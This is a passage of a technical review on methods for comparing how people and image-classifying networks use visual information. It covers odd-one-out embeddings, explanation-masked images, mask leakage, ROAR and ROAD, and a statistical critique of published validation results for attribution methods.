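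### Odd-one-out judgements

Researchers can also ask which properties of objects matter to a system, instead of which pixels. In the odd-one-out task, an observer sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object supplies a context, so people may pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but perhaps not when it is wine.

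A model called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding) gives each object a list of scores that can't be negative, most of them near zero. It defines the similarity of two objects as the sum of the products of their scores, and predicts that an observer will pair objects $i$ and $j$ with probability

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

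In an invented example, a tomato scores $(2, 0)$ on "food" and "drink", milk $(1, 1)$, wine $(1, 2)$ and a table $(0, 0)$. The model pairs the tomato with milk 79 per cent of the time when the third item is the table. When the third item is wine, it pairs milk with wine 58 per cent of the time, leaving the tomato out.

The choices alone determine the similarities but not the scores, because rotating every object's list of scores by the same angle leaves all the products, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. SPoSE produces particular dimensions because it constrains scores to be non-negative and pushes many of them towards zero. People can usually name these dimensions, but the names depend partly on those assumptions.

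The main human data set, THINGS, contains 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200, and the model predicts the rest. How well any model can do is limited by how much people agree with each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts this limit at 67.7 per cent of judgements, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

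Closed models can also do the task, since it requires only a choice. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues, who collected judgements from ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They recovered 66 dimensions for each model and for people. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with the human ones and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places.

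The 66 human dimensions listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "animal-related", "food-related", "red" and "circular or round". Some describe appearance and others meaning. In 2025, Mahner and colleagues compared people with an image classifier and found that the network's dimensions were mainly visual, while people's were mainly semantic. For networks like this classifier, researchers usually compute the odd-one-out choice from internal activations, which they can't access in a closed model.

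These dimensions provide different information from a pixel map. An object's score for "animal-related" applies across all contexts, so it has no location in a picture. A pixel map shows which parts of one picture matter, but not which property makes them matter. Two systems could both rate bears as highly animal-related and still recognise a particular bear by different parts of the photograph. The tasks also differ, since judging how similar objects are need not involve the same information as identifying one seen for 100 milliseconds.

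### What the maps cost

Murray and Gold's students completed 1,200 to 1,500 trials in an hour. At that rate, these are the times one person would need to supply the responses for a single photograph:

| Method | Responses per photograph | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbles, as Muzellec and colleagues ran it | 900 | 36 to 45 minutes |
| LIME, with Zest's default settings | 1,000 | 40 to 50 minutes |
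| Classification image of 196 patches | at least 1,300 | about an hour |
| RISE with 4,000 masks | 4,000 | about 3 hours |
| Classification image of every pixel | at least 336,000 | 224 to 280 hours |

The figures for LIME and RISE underestimate the number of trials needed with people, who give right or wrong answers instead of exact scores. All five figures are still far smaller than the billion or more trials needed to estimate a person's gradient by finite differences. The methods need fewer trials because they test regions instead of single pixels and change many regions at once, so every trial provides evidence about all of them.

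A network that processes a thousand images a second can complete 128,000 queries in about two minutes. The 36,000 Bubbles trials with people amount to 24 to 30 hours of testing, and extending them from 40 photographs to the full set of 200 would take 180,000 trials. Muzellec and colleagues give this amount of testing as their reason for seeking a faster way to generate candidate explanations using networks.

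Measuring a human map is easier to justify when a researcher wants to compare people with many networks. The same human map can be used for every network and every later attribution method, whereas masks based on a network's map require new human trials whenever that map changes. Random windows can also reveal the importance of any part of the picture. If people use the river and the network's map ranks it no higher than the sky, masks made from that map may never isolate the river, but some random windows will.

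## Making masked images from one network's explanation

Bubbles takes hundreds of trials per photograph because the experimenter doesn't know in advance which regions matter. Masking photographs according to the explained model's attribution map needs fewer trials, because the map predicts which regions matter before any person is tested. Muzellec and colleagues collected at least 36 answers per masked picture, so testing people on 40 photographs at one pixel budget takes about 1,440 trials, compared with 36,000 for their Bubbles maps.

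### The recipe

Muzellec and colleagues make an explanation-masked image (EMI) in five steps:

1. Compute the explained model's attribution map for the photograph, using one attribution method.
2. Take the absolute value of every score.
3. Rescale the scores in each colour channel to run from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the top $p$ per cent of pixels.
5. Paint the rest a uniform grey.

The pixel budget $p$ takes 12 values: 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 50. With 12 attribution methods and 200 photographs, one explained model yields 28,800 EMIs. A network that classifies a thousand images a second can process them in about half a minute.

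Because the mask uses absolute values, it also keeps evidence against the object. Suppose an ear has a score of 0.6 for "bear", and a muzzle that looks rather like a dog's has a score of −0.8. The muzzle ranks above the ear. An EMI therefore shows the parts of the image that most influence the network's score in either direction, and some of these parts may make the bear harder to recognise.

Rescaling each channel separately can also change the ranking. If the red scores run from 0 to 10 and the blue scores from 0 to 1, a red score of 8 becomes 0.8 and a blue score of 0.9 stays at 0.9, so the blue value now ranks above the red one.

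The description of the fourth step leaves open whether a pixel stays visible when any one of its three channels passes the cutoff or only when all three do. The top 5 per cent of the 150,528 values in a colour image is about 7,500, which could belong to 2,500 pixels (5 per cent of the picture) or to 7,500 (15 per cent). Anyone repeating the experiment should count the visible pixels.

### Positive and negative EMIs

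A positive EMI keeps the highest-scoring pixels, and a negative EMI keeps all the others. Al-Ghetaa labels both by a percentile cutoff instead of a pixel budget:

| Percentile cutoff | Visible in the positive EMI | Visible in the negative EMI |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 50% | 50% |
| 85th | 15% | 85% |
| 95th | 5% | 95% |

Positive EMIs test whether the high-scoring pixels are sufficient, and negative EMIs test whether they are necessary.

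Muzellec and colleagues say their masks test whether the high-scoring pixels are sufficient and whether they are necessary, but their method produces only positive EMIs, which can't show necessity. Alghetaa and colleagues made positive and negative EMIs for networks but showed people only the positive ones, because the negative ones had tracked map similarity less well. So these experiments don't show whether people need the pixels that the network ranks highest.

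### The expected accuracy curve

If a map ranks pixels well, shrinking the budget of a positive EMI should not affect accuracy at first, because the mask removes only pixels that the system doesn't need. Accuracy should fall once the mask cuts into the informative region. Muzellec and colleagues found this pattern for many combinations of network and attribution method. On negative EMIs, accuracy should rise with the cutoff, because less of the picture is missing. Alghetaa and colleagues found that it did.

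The curve also shows which budgets are useful for comparing two systems. Take four photographs in which the informative region covers 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the pixels, and a system that scores 0.95 when the whole region is visible and guesses otherwise:

| Pixel budget | Accuracy on the four photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 15% | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.84 |
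| 5% | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 50 and 1 per cent, the system does equally well on every photograph, so its image-level accuracies can't correlate with another system's. At the budgets in between, some agreement comes from how the photographs are framed. A bear's head and body are both larger in a close-up than in a distant shot, so a system that needs the head and one that needs the body may both fail first on the close-ups.

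Muzellec and colleagues take the plateau as evidence that the effect depends on what the map explains, not just on how many pixels are missing. The plateau alone can't establish this, because any observer who tolerates some missing pixels will also show one with random masks. Testing the claim requires measuring how much further the budget can shrink with the map's mask than with a random one. Muzellec and colleagues compare EMIs with cut-out objects, Bubbles regions and masks from a different attribution method, but not with random masks.

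### Choosing the cutoff

Al-Ghetaa looked at the EMIs at each level and chose a single cutoff for the human experiment, the 85th percentile, because it preserved enough context. This sensibly avoids wasting trials on unrecognisable pictures. But it means the test of whether the network's explanation suits people depends partly on a person's judgement of what is recognisable, and a different cutoff might have favoured a different attribution method.

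Muzellec and colleagues scanned twelve budgets, which removes that judgement and shows whether a result holds across the range, but also gives twelve chances to find a high correlation. A researcher who wants to report a single budget can do so safely by choosing it on one set of photographs and measuring the correlation on another.

Al-Ghetaa introduced EMIs for another purpose, comparing maps from different attribution methods, and the results seemed to favour a large budget. Because raw maps differ in scale and texture, Al-Ghetaa compared the masked photographs and scored each comparison by its "sharpness". This is the proportion of photographs for which method A's result is closer to B's result for the same photograph than to B's results for other photographs on average. Mean sharpness was 0.68 for raw maps and 0.99 for EMIs at the 50th percentile.

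Much of this improvement probably comes from the photograph. Two EMIs of one bear picture contain pixels from the same picture, so they would resemble each other even if the masks were random. Let $q$ be the proportion of visible pixels and $\sigma^2$ the average squared difference between a photograph and the grey fill. For independent random masks, the expected squared distance per pixel is

$$2q(1-q)\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ for the same photograph}, \qquad 2q\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ for unrelated photographs}.$$

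At $q = 0.5$ the first distance is half the second, so random masks would also have a sharpness close to 1. At $q = 0.2$ the first distance is four fifths of the second, which may explain why sharpness declined between the 50th and 80th percentiles. Sharpness rose again above the 80th, which this calculation doesn't predict. EMIs are useful for testing observers, but a small distance between two EMIs is poor evidence that two explanations agree.

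### Choosing the fill

A grey background is simple and contains no objects, but it makes the outline of the kept region conspicuous. Al-Ghetaa came to think that a phase-scrambled background would have been better. Phase scrambling treats a picture as a sum of wave patterns, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts its position at random. This produces a cloudy texture that has the contrast of a natural photograph but contains nothing recognisable. The edges of a mask stand out less against this texture than against grey.

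Al-Ghetaa repeated the network comparison with such a background, using VGG-16 as the explained model and ResNet-50 as the comparison system. The error bars from resampling the data were smaller, and the general pattern of results was the same. The human experiment was too expensive to repeat.

That leaves the more important case, human viewers, untested. The worry is that grey fill produces silhouettes, which people may be much better at recognising than VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are, so a change of fill that hardly matters to these networks could still matter to a person. Muzellec and colleagues used grey for all their EMIs.

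### Outlines that reveal the object

If an attribution map follows the outline of a bear, the positive EMI shows only a bear-shaped region, and the negative EMI shows everything except that region. An observer could identify the bear in either image from the mask's outline alone.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much a mask reveals about a photograph's class by training a network on masks alone. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. With masks from integrated gradients smoothed by SmoothGrad, the network classified almost 80 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full photographs and 10 per cent for guessing.

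They explain the problem using mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits that knowing $A$ provides about $B$, on average. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked and filled picture, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side is what an observer can learn about the class from the masked picture. The first term on the right, which the experimenter wants to measure, is the part that comes from the remaining pixel values. The second is what the mask reveals about the class, and the third is how much the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the picture.

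Suppose there are two equally common classes, the mask always reveals the class, and the remaining pixels carry no information about it. The first term is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit. Grey fill leaves the mask visible, so the third term is 0 and the observer learns the class perfectly, even though the remaining pixels are uninformative. If the fill hid the mask completely, the third term would be 1 bit and the observer would learn nothing about the class.

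To make masks harder to detect, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves all the equations together, then adds a little random noise. They call the test that uses this fill ROAD, short for Remove and Debias.

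The fill changed which attribution methods looked good. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods in two ways: by how fast accuracy fell when they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, and by how well it held up when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.58 with the new fill.

ROAD doesn't show which attribution method is best in general. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) used it to rank eight methods on aerial photographs with one network and on pictures of food with another, and the rankings still differed. But researchers still treat leakage as a problem worth correcting. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a new attribution method and includes ROAD scores for this reason.

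The 80 per cent figure overstates the danger of leakage for EMIs, because Rong and colleagues trained a network specifically to recognise objects from masks. Muzellec and colleagues did not train their networks on masks, and networks trained on photographs may be poor at recognising objects from outlines, which people can do without training. Leakage therefore probably raises human accuracy on positive EMIs and makes the network's chosen pixels look more sufficient for people than they are. On negative EMIs it makes those pixels look less necessary, because the shape of the hole identifies the object. Leakage raises agreement between two systems if both can recognise objects from outlines, and may lower it if only one can.

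The fill from ROAD is also unsuitable for positive EMIs with small budgets. If 5 per cent of the pixels remain, scattered evenly, there are about 2,500 of them, as many as in a 50 by 50 thumbnail. Averaging between them would restore a blurred version of the whole photograph, including the parts the mask was supposed to hide. An observer may do something similar mentally when the fill is grey. A speckled mask can therefore preserve the general layout of a scene with the same number of pixels that, in a compact mask, would show only an ear.

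### Pictures unlike the training photographs

A network may fail on a masked photograph because the mask removed something it needs or because it was not trained on mostly grey pictures. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how large the second effect can be. ResNet-50 normally classifies 76.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on pictures degraded in the same way reached 63.5 per cent, so the pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

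They designed their benchmark, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), to test attribution methods with this in mind. They compute a map for every training and test photograph, remove the highest-scoring pixels, train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs, and measure how far its accuracy falls. If the maps are good, the fall should be large. They tested 18 attribution methods on three sets of photographs and trained five networks for each condition.

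An example with artificial data shows why Hooker and colleagues retrain their models. Only 4 of the 16 input values carried any information, and the researchers removed the useless ones first. Without retraining, a model's accuracy dropped quickly even though it had lost only useless values. The accuracy of retrained models did not drop until 75 per cent of the values were gone and the researchers began removing the informative ones.

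*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. Rong and colleagues later measured this leakage. The retrained network is also different from the one whose map is being tested, which rules out retraining for EMIs because the aim is to compare the explained model itself with another system.

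Any network that hasn't trained on masked images is less accurate on them because they look strange. The effect on agreement again depends on which two systems are compared. Two networks trained on the same photographs may make the same errors because they respond to the grey speckle in the same way, not because of how they recognise the bear. A person who copes easily with the speckle will agree with neither network.

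### Why SmoothGrad fails one test and passes another

In the tests by Hooker and colleagues, removing the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest did less damage than removing random ones. SmoothGrad was also often worse than a single unsmoothed map when applied to plain gradients or integrated gradients. Yet Muzellec and colleagues found that SmoothGrad applied to saliency gave the best behavioural agreement of their twelve methods. Several differences between the studies help explain this.

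The most important may be the treatment of signs. Hooker and colleagues averaged signed gradients, whereas saliency is already an absolute value. Suppose two pixels have these gradients on four noisy copies of a photograph:

| Pixel | Gradients | Average | Average of absolute values | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary SmoothGrad ranks B first, but averaging absolute values or squares ranks A first. The squared version was among the best methods in the ROAR tests and did far better than random removal. Smoothed saliency may therefore be more like a method that Hooker and colleagues recommend than the one they criticise.

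Leakage is another likely cause. Rong and colleagues compared four related methods. With a fixed fill, smoothed integrated gradients came last when they removed the highest-scoring pixels and first when they removed the lowest-scoring ones. With the fill that hides the mask, it came first in both tests. SmoothGrad's masks reveal the class so well that a retrained network can classify a picture by the shape of the hole, which makes the removed pixels look unimportant.

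The two studies also differ in that ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels, while a positive EMI keeps them. When Hooker and colleagues kept those pixels instead, they found that all the methods performed about equally well and concluded that keeping pixels is an easier test to pass. Finally, ROAR tests whether a map identifies informative pixels, while Muzellec and colleagues test whether two systems respond alike to a mask. A method can do well on the second test without doing well on the first, so the success of smoothed saliency with EMIs doesn't establish that its maps are the most accurate.

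### Scraps that only one network can read

Grey speckle usually makes networks fail, but they can succeed when the specks are carefully chosen. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) started with complete CIFAR-10 photographs and repeatedly masked the pixel that least affected the network's confidence. They stopped when 5 per cent of the pixels, about 51 of 1,024, were left.

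| What remains visible | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

The networks classified the masked images about as accurately as the full photographs, and with slightly more confidence. Four people who saw 100 of the masked images named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network classifies an image confidently from pixels that mean nothing to a person.

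They found the same problem with ordinary-sized photographs. An ImageNet network needed, on average, 9 per cent of the pixels to be at least 90 per cent confident, and many of those pixels lay near the borders. For a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included the bamboo.

New networks trained only on the selected pixels did almost as well on the matching test pictures as networks trained on full photographs, so the pixels carry real statistical information about the class. But a network trained on full photographs can't necessarily classify images from pixels selected for another network. One ResNet18 scored 94.8 per cent on pixels selected for it, while a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting point scored 25.8 per cent on the same pixels.

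This matters for EMIs because the mask keeps pixels that suit the explained network, which may therefore do well where the comparison system fails, even if the two handle intact photographs alike. Two copies of ResNet18 trained on the same data would then look like systems with different strategies. The effect is probably weaker with ordinary attribution maps, since Carter and colleagues searched directly for pixels that keep the network confident, while a saliency map takes one backward pass. When both systems are networks, a researcher can measure the advantage by making masks from each network and testing both networks on both sets. When the comparison system is a person, masks can be made only from the network.

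High accuracy by the explained model on its own EMIs is therefore weak evidence that the masks show anything a person could use. People's accuracy on the same images is the more relevant check.

### Joining fragments

People have their own advantage, because they can often join scattered pieces of an outline into an object. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on pictures from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. They broke the outlines into either dots or short line segments, which, unlike dots, show the direction of the contour at each point. People saw highly fragmented versions first, then progressively more complete ones until they could identify the object.

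People and networks were perfect on the original colour photographs. On the fragmented pictures, people's accuracy ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on the degree of fragmentation, while most networks stayed only slightly above chance, which is 8 per cent with 12 categories. Every network did far worse than people, and some did poorly even on complete outlines. Line segments were easier than dots for people and some networks.

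The gradual presentation may have helped people by letting them build on what they had seen in earlier versions. The pictures also differed from EMIs, which keep the colours of the photograph. Still, a speckled EMI often leaves pieces of an object's edges, so a person may recognise a bear by joining pieces that a network treats separately. This raises human accuracy and lowers agreement with networks, and the effect should be larger for a mask that leaves short stretches of edge than for one that leaves isolated dots.

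Mask texture is also a problem when the two sets of masked pictures come from different procedures. Muzellec and colleagues blurred their Bubbles maps and softened the edges of the visible regions, but their EMIs have hard edges and, when made from saliency maps, can consist of many small pieces. If people do better on the EMIs, the network's regions may be better, or the scattered pieces may have revealed more of the layout with the same visible area.

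### Control masks

To isolate the map's contribution from the effect of masking in general, a researcher needs control images that match the EMIs in everything except the explanation. One option is a random mask with the same number of pixels, but choosing the pixels independently produces scattered specks, which differ in texture from most attribution masks. Shifting or flipping the real mask keeps its texture but moves it to the wrong place.

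| Control | What stays the same | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| The same mask, shifted or flipped | Budget and texture | Whether the location of the visible pixels matters |
| Mask from another photograph | Budget, texture and the tendency to favour the centre | Whether the mask has to fit this particular picture |
| Mask from an edge filter | Budget and an emphasis on edges | Whether the network's map adds anything to the edges in the picture |
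| Outline only, with the visible pixels painted one colour | The shape of the mask | Whether the shape alone reveals the object |

A mask from another photograph is especially informative if that photograph shows a different object. If a chair-shaped mask is laid over a photograph of a bear and the observer must choose between "bear" and "chair", accuracy below 50 per cent would show that the observer is using the mask's outline. On pictures that show only the outline, an observer who learns nothing from the shape should score about 50 per cent.

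The edge filter comes from Hooker and colleagues, who used the Sobel filter, a standard one that needs no trained network. Removing the pixels it ranked highest did at least as much damage as removing those ranked highest by plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. If an attribution method can't beat an edge filter, we have no reason to think the result depends on the network's explanation rather than just on the visibility of edges.

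If each person sees each photograph only once, either separate groups of participants must view the EMIs and the four controls, or each person must see different photographs in different versions. With 40 photographs and 36 answers each, the five conditions take 7,200 trials at one pixel budget, a fifth as many as the Bubbles maps required. The number of photographs limits the comparison more than the number of trials does. If the correlation between two systems were 0.60 on the EMIs and 0.50 on the shifted masks, the map's placement would account for a difference of only 0.10, which would be hard to distinguish from chance with 40 photographs.

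## Testing the proxy on two networks whose explanations are known

Researchers can check the behavioural proxy before relying on it by trying it on two networks whose files they have. They can then compute both networks' attribution maps, measure how similar the maps are, and see whether the networks' responses to EMIs lead to the same answer. Muzellec and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. For one attribution method, compute both networks' maps of every photograph and measure how close they are. The average over the photographs is the method's map similarity.
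2. Make EMIs from the explained model's maps, give them to both networks, and correlate the networks' image-level accuracies. This correlation is the method's behavioural proxy.
3. Repeat both steps for every attribution method, and check whether the methods with higher map similarity also have a higher proxy.

Here are made-up results for four methods:

| Attribution method | Map similarity | Rank | Behavioural proxy | Rank |
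|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed saliency | 0.050 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 0.030 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Deconvolution | 0.020 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, is 0.8 here because only the two middle methods have swapped places. The published validation results are correlations of this kind, with one point per attribution method.

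Map similarity is the inverse of the L2 distance between two maps. Muzellec and colleagues define it for a method $m$ as

$$s(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\lVert A_i - B_i \rVert_2 + \epsilon},$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two networks' maps of photograph $i$, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero when the maps are identical.

### Ranking methods within one pair

Suppose a second pair of networks has proxies of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10 for the same four methods, and map similarities a tenth as large as the first pair's. The ranks are unchanged, so the validation correlation is again 0.8, although these two networks are much less alike. The test therefore shows whether the proxy can rank attribution methods within one pair of networks, but not whether a proxy of 0.5 means that two systems have similar explanations.

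The papers sometimes draw the broader conclusion anyway, although it doesn't follow from a ranking of methods. In their abstract on ResNet-50 and AlexNet, Alghetaa and colleagues take their validation result as a sign of "strong alignment between the two models' explanations". Muzellec and colleagues write that performance on the masked images reveals whether two systems rely on comparable visual strategies.

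To test the broader claim, a researcher would hold the attribution method fixed and vary the networks, then check whether pairs with more similar maps also have higher proxies. Muzellec and colleagues used 11 networks, which form 55 pairs, enough for a first attempt. But they paired each network only with the one that behaved most like it on intact photographs. For example, VGG19 served as the explained model for ResNet-50, and the two correlated at 0.74 before any masking. Because they chose every pair for its similarity, their results can't show how low the proxy falls when two networks differ.

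### The published results

Alghetaa and colleagues first reported a validation correlation of 0.65 ($p = 0.003$), using 200 photographs with ResNet-50 as the explained model and AlexNet as the comparison system. In their other 2024 paper, they made EMIs from six networks using ten attribution methods and found correlations of about 0.7 for all the models. The networks, listed in Al-Ghetaa's thesis, include MobileNet (a small network designed for phones), SimCLR (trained without labels) and a vision transformer (which divides the image into patches instead of using convolutional layers).

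Positive EMIs gave higher correlations than negative ones. One likely reason is that a negative EMI at a high cutoff shows nearly the whole photograph whichever attribution method made it, so the proxies hardly differ between methods, which makes the methods hard to rank.

Muzellec and colleagues extended the test to 11 networks and 12 methods. They randomly split the 160 photographs not reserved for people into halves 20 times, using one half to choose each network's partner and the other to test the proxy. For ResNet-50, the validation correlation was 0.70 ($p = 0.04$). They report that the proxy recovered the order of the methods in "most models", so it evidently failed in some.

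They also averaged each method's proxy over all the pairs:

| Rank | Attribution method |
|---|---|
| 1 | Smoothed saliency (0.73) |
| 2 | Input × gradient |
| 3 | Integrated gradients |
| 4 | Smoothed input × gradient |
| 5 | Guided backpropagation |
| 6 | Gradient SHAP |
| 7 | Saliency |
| 8 | Occlusion |
| 9 | Feature permutation |
| 10 | Feature ablation |
| 11 | Smoothed deconvolution |
| 12 | Deconvolution (0.66) |

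(Gradient SHAP is a relative of integrated gradients that averages gradients over several baselines. Feature permutation resembles feature ablation but shuffles values instead of blanking them.)

The averages of 0.66 to 0.73 come from the second step and measure how well two networks agree on which EMIs are hard. Although they are close to the validation result of 0.70, they don't show that the proxy tracks map similarity. They are also close to the 0.74 that ResNet-50 and VGG19 reached on intact photographs, which suggests that much of this agreement existed before masking.

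The difference of 0.07 between the best and worst methods is small. With 80 photographs, a single correlation of 0.73 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.82. Averaging over 11 pairs makes the difference more reliable. In a related test that used behaviour on intact photographs as its standard, Muzellec and colleagues also found a clear advantage for smoothed saliency over deconvolution ($p < 0.001$). But that test treats every combination of network pair and pixel budget as a separate observation, and the 12 budgets for one pair are far from independent. It would be safer to average over the budgets first and then compare the 11 pairs.

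### How much the correlations can support

None of the papers gives a confidence interval for its validation result, but their figures are enough to calculate one. With 12 attribution methods, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.91, so the proxy could rank the methods almost perfectly or only slightly better than chance. Each data point is a method, so using more photographs would make the points more precise but would not add any.

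Even 12 may overstate the number of independent points, because many of the methods are closely related. Saliency, input × gradient and deconvolution each appear in a plain and a smoothed version. Integrated gradients is closely related to gradient SHAP, and occlusion, feature ablation and feature permutation are closely related to one another. With guided backpropagation in a group of its own, the 12 methods form six groups. If they carried only as much information as six unrelated methods, the interval would run from −0.26 to 0.96.

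The choice of pixel budget is a further problem. Muzellec and colleagues calculated the validation correlation at each of their 12 budgets and reported the highest. They say openly that this shows only that at least one suitable budget exists for each pair. Chance alone can make that maximum quite high. If the proxy were unrelated to map similarity, a correlation over 12 methods would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$. The largest of 12 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected maximum would be

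$$1.63 \times 0.30 \approx 0.49.$$

Neighbouring budgets produce similar EMIs, so the 12 correlations are not independent and the real figure would be lower. A result of 0.70 is still above what selection alone would usually produce. With 12 independent budgets, the chance of a maximum at least that high would be roughly 7 per cent, so the result is weaker evidence than the reported $p$-value suggests. Muzellec and colleagues could avoid the problem by also choosing the budget on the half of the photographs they used to pick the partner network.

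Some of the reported $p$-values don't match the correlations. The result for ResNet-50 appears as $r(11) = 0.70$, which by the usual convention means 13 points, but there were only 12 methods. With either 12 or 13 points, the $p$-value should be about 0.01. The reported value of 0.04 would fit about nine points, or it may be an average over the 20 splits.

The earlier abstract has the opposite discrepancy. If Alghetaa and colleagues used ten methods, as in their other 2024 paper, a correlation of 0.65 would give a $p$-value of about 0.04, not 0.003. They would have needed 18 or 19 points to reach 0.003. They don't state in the abstract how many methods they compared, so the number of points needs checking before anyone relies on the $p$-value. Muzellec and colleagues list their paper as under revision at *Communications Psychology* in October 2025, and a later version may settle some of these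 details.

Positive correlations in many pairs would be stronger evidence than one correlation of 0.70, but only if the correlations could have differed between pairs. All the pairs use the same 12 methods, and some methods may produce similar maps and a high proxy for almost any two networks. A simple control is to correlate the proxies from one pair with the map similarities from another. If the proxies from ResNet-50 and VGG19 matched the map similarities of two unrelated networks just as well, they would reflect a general property of the attribution methods rather than anything ResNet-50 and VGG19 have in common.

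### Problems with the distance between maps

Map similarity, which the papers call the "ground truth", measures only how close two arrays of numbers are. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that attribution methods are hard to evaluate because no true attributions exist to compare them with. A proxy that matched map similarity perfectly would have all the same faults.

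L2 distance depends on the scale of the scores. Al-Ghetaa warns that one method may give values from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to 250, and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1. Muzellec and colleagues describe rescaling the maps when they compare attribution methods with training runs, but their formula for map similarity doesn't include this step. If they didn't rescale the maps, dividing all of one method's scores by 100 would raise its map similarity a hundredfold without changing any EMI.

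Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because L2 distance still favours sparse maps. Take maps of 100 pixels:

| Pair of maps | L2 distance | Inverse | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each highlights one pixel, and the two pixels differ | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ | 0.71 | −0.01 |
| Both have scores spread from 0 to 1 and differ by 0.2 at every pixel | $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2^2} = 2.0$ | 0.50 | about 0.8 |

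The sparse maps are closer in L2 distance than two dense maps with nearly the same pattern, even though the sparse maps have nothing in common. Correlation gives the dense pair the higher similarity. Both measures give the same result whether the two highlighted pixels in the sparse maps are neighbours or in opposite corners. Blurring the maps slightly before comparing them would make those with nearby highlights count as more similar.

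It also matters whether the distances are averaged before or after they are inverted. In 2024, Alghetaa and colleagues took the inverse of the mean distance, while the 2025 formula takes the mean of the inverse distances. Suppose one method's maps lie 2 units apart on one photograph and 50 on another, while a second method's maps lie 10 apart on both. The older formula gives 0.04 for the first method and 0.10 for the second. The newer one gives 0.26 and 0.10, so the ranking flips because the first method's maps are close on one photograph.

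Map similarity and EMIs also treat signs differently. If an ear is evidence for a bear in one network and equally strong evidence against it in the other, their signed maps differ greatly at the ear. The masks use absolute values, so both networks' masks would keep the ear.

Muzellec and colleagues checked whether their choice of distance mattered. They compared L2 distance with two alternatives, using ConvNeXt's smoothed saliency maps for 50 photographs. The first was L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. The second was LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in a neural network and tends to agree with people's judgements of similarity. L2 correlated with L1 at 0.68 and with LPIPS at 0.51, and Muzellec and colleagues describe the resulting rank orders as nearly identical.

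Those correlations are too low for that description. At a rank correlation of 0.51, two similarity measures order about a third of pairs of cases differently, and at 0.68 about a quarter. The check also used only one attribution method, so it compared only rankings of images. The validation depends on the ranking of the 12 methods, which could change even if the ranking of images within each method stayed the same.

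Al-Ghetaa's sharpness scores don't justify using L2 distance for map similarity either. Al-Ghetaa chose L2 because it gave good sharpness on EMIs, but map similarity compares the raw maps, for which sharpness was much lower. Across six distances and all 45 pairs of ten methods on ResNet-50, sharpness averaged 0.68 for raw maps and 0.99 for EMIs. Even on EMIs, LPIPS overtook the average of the other distances above the 80th percentile, and Al-Ghetaa recommends LPIPS for the next stage but then uses L2.

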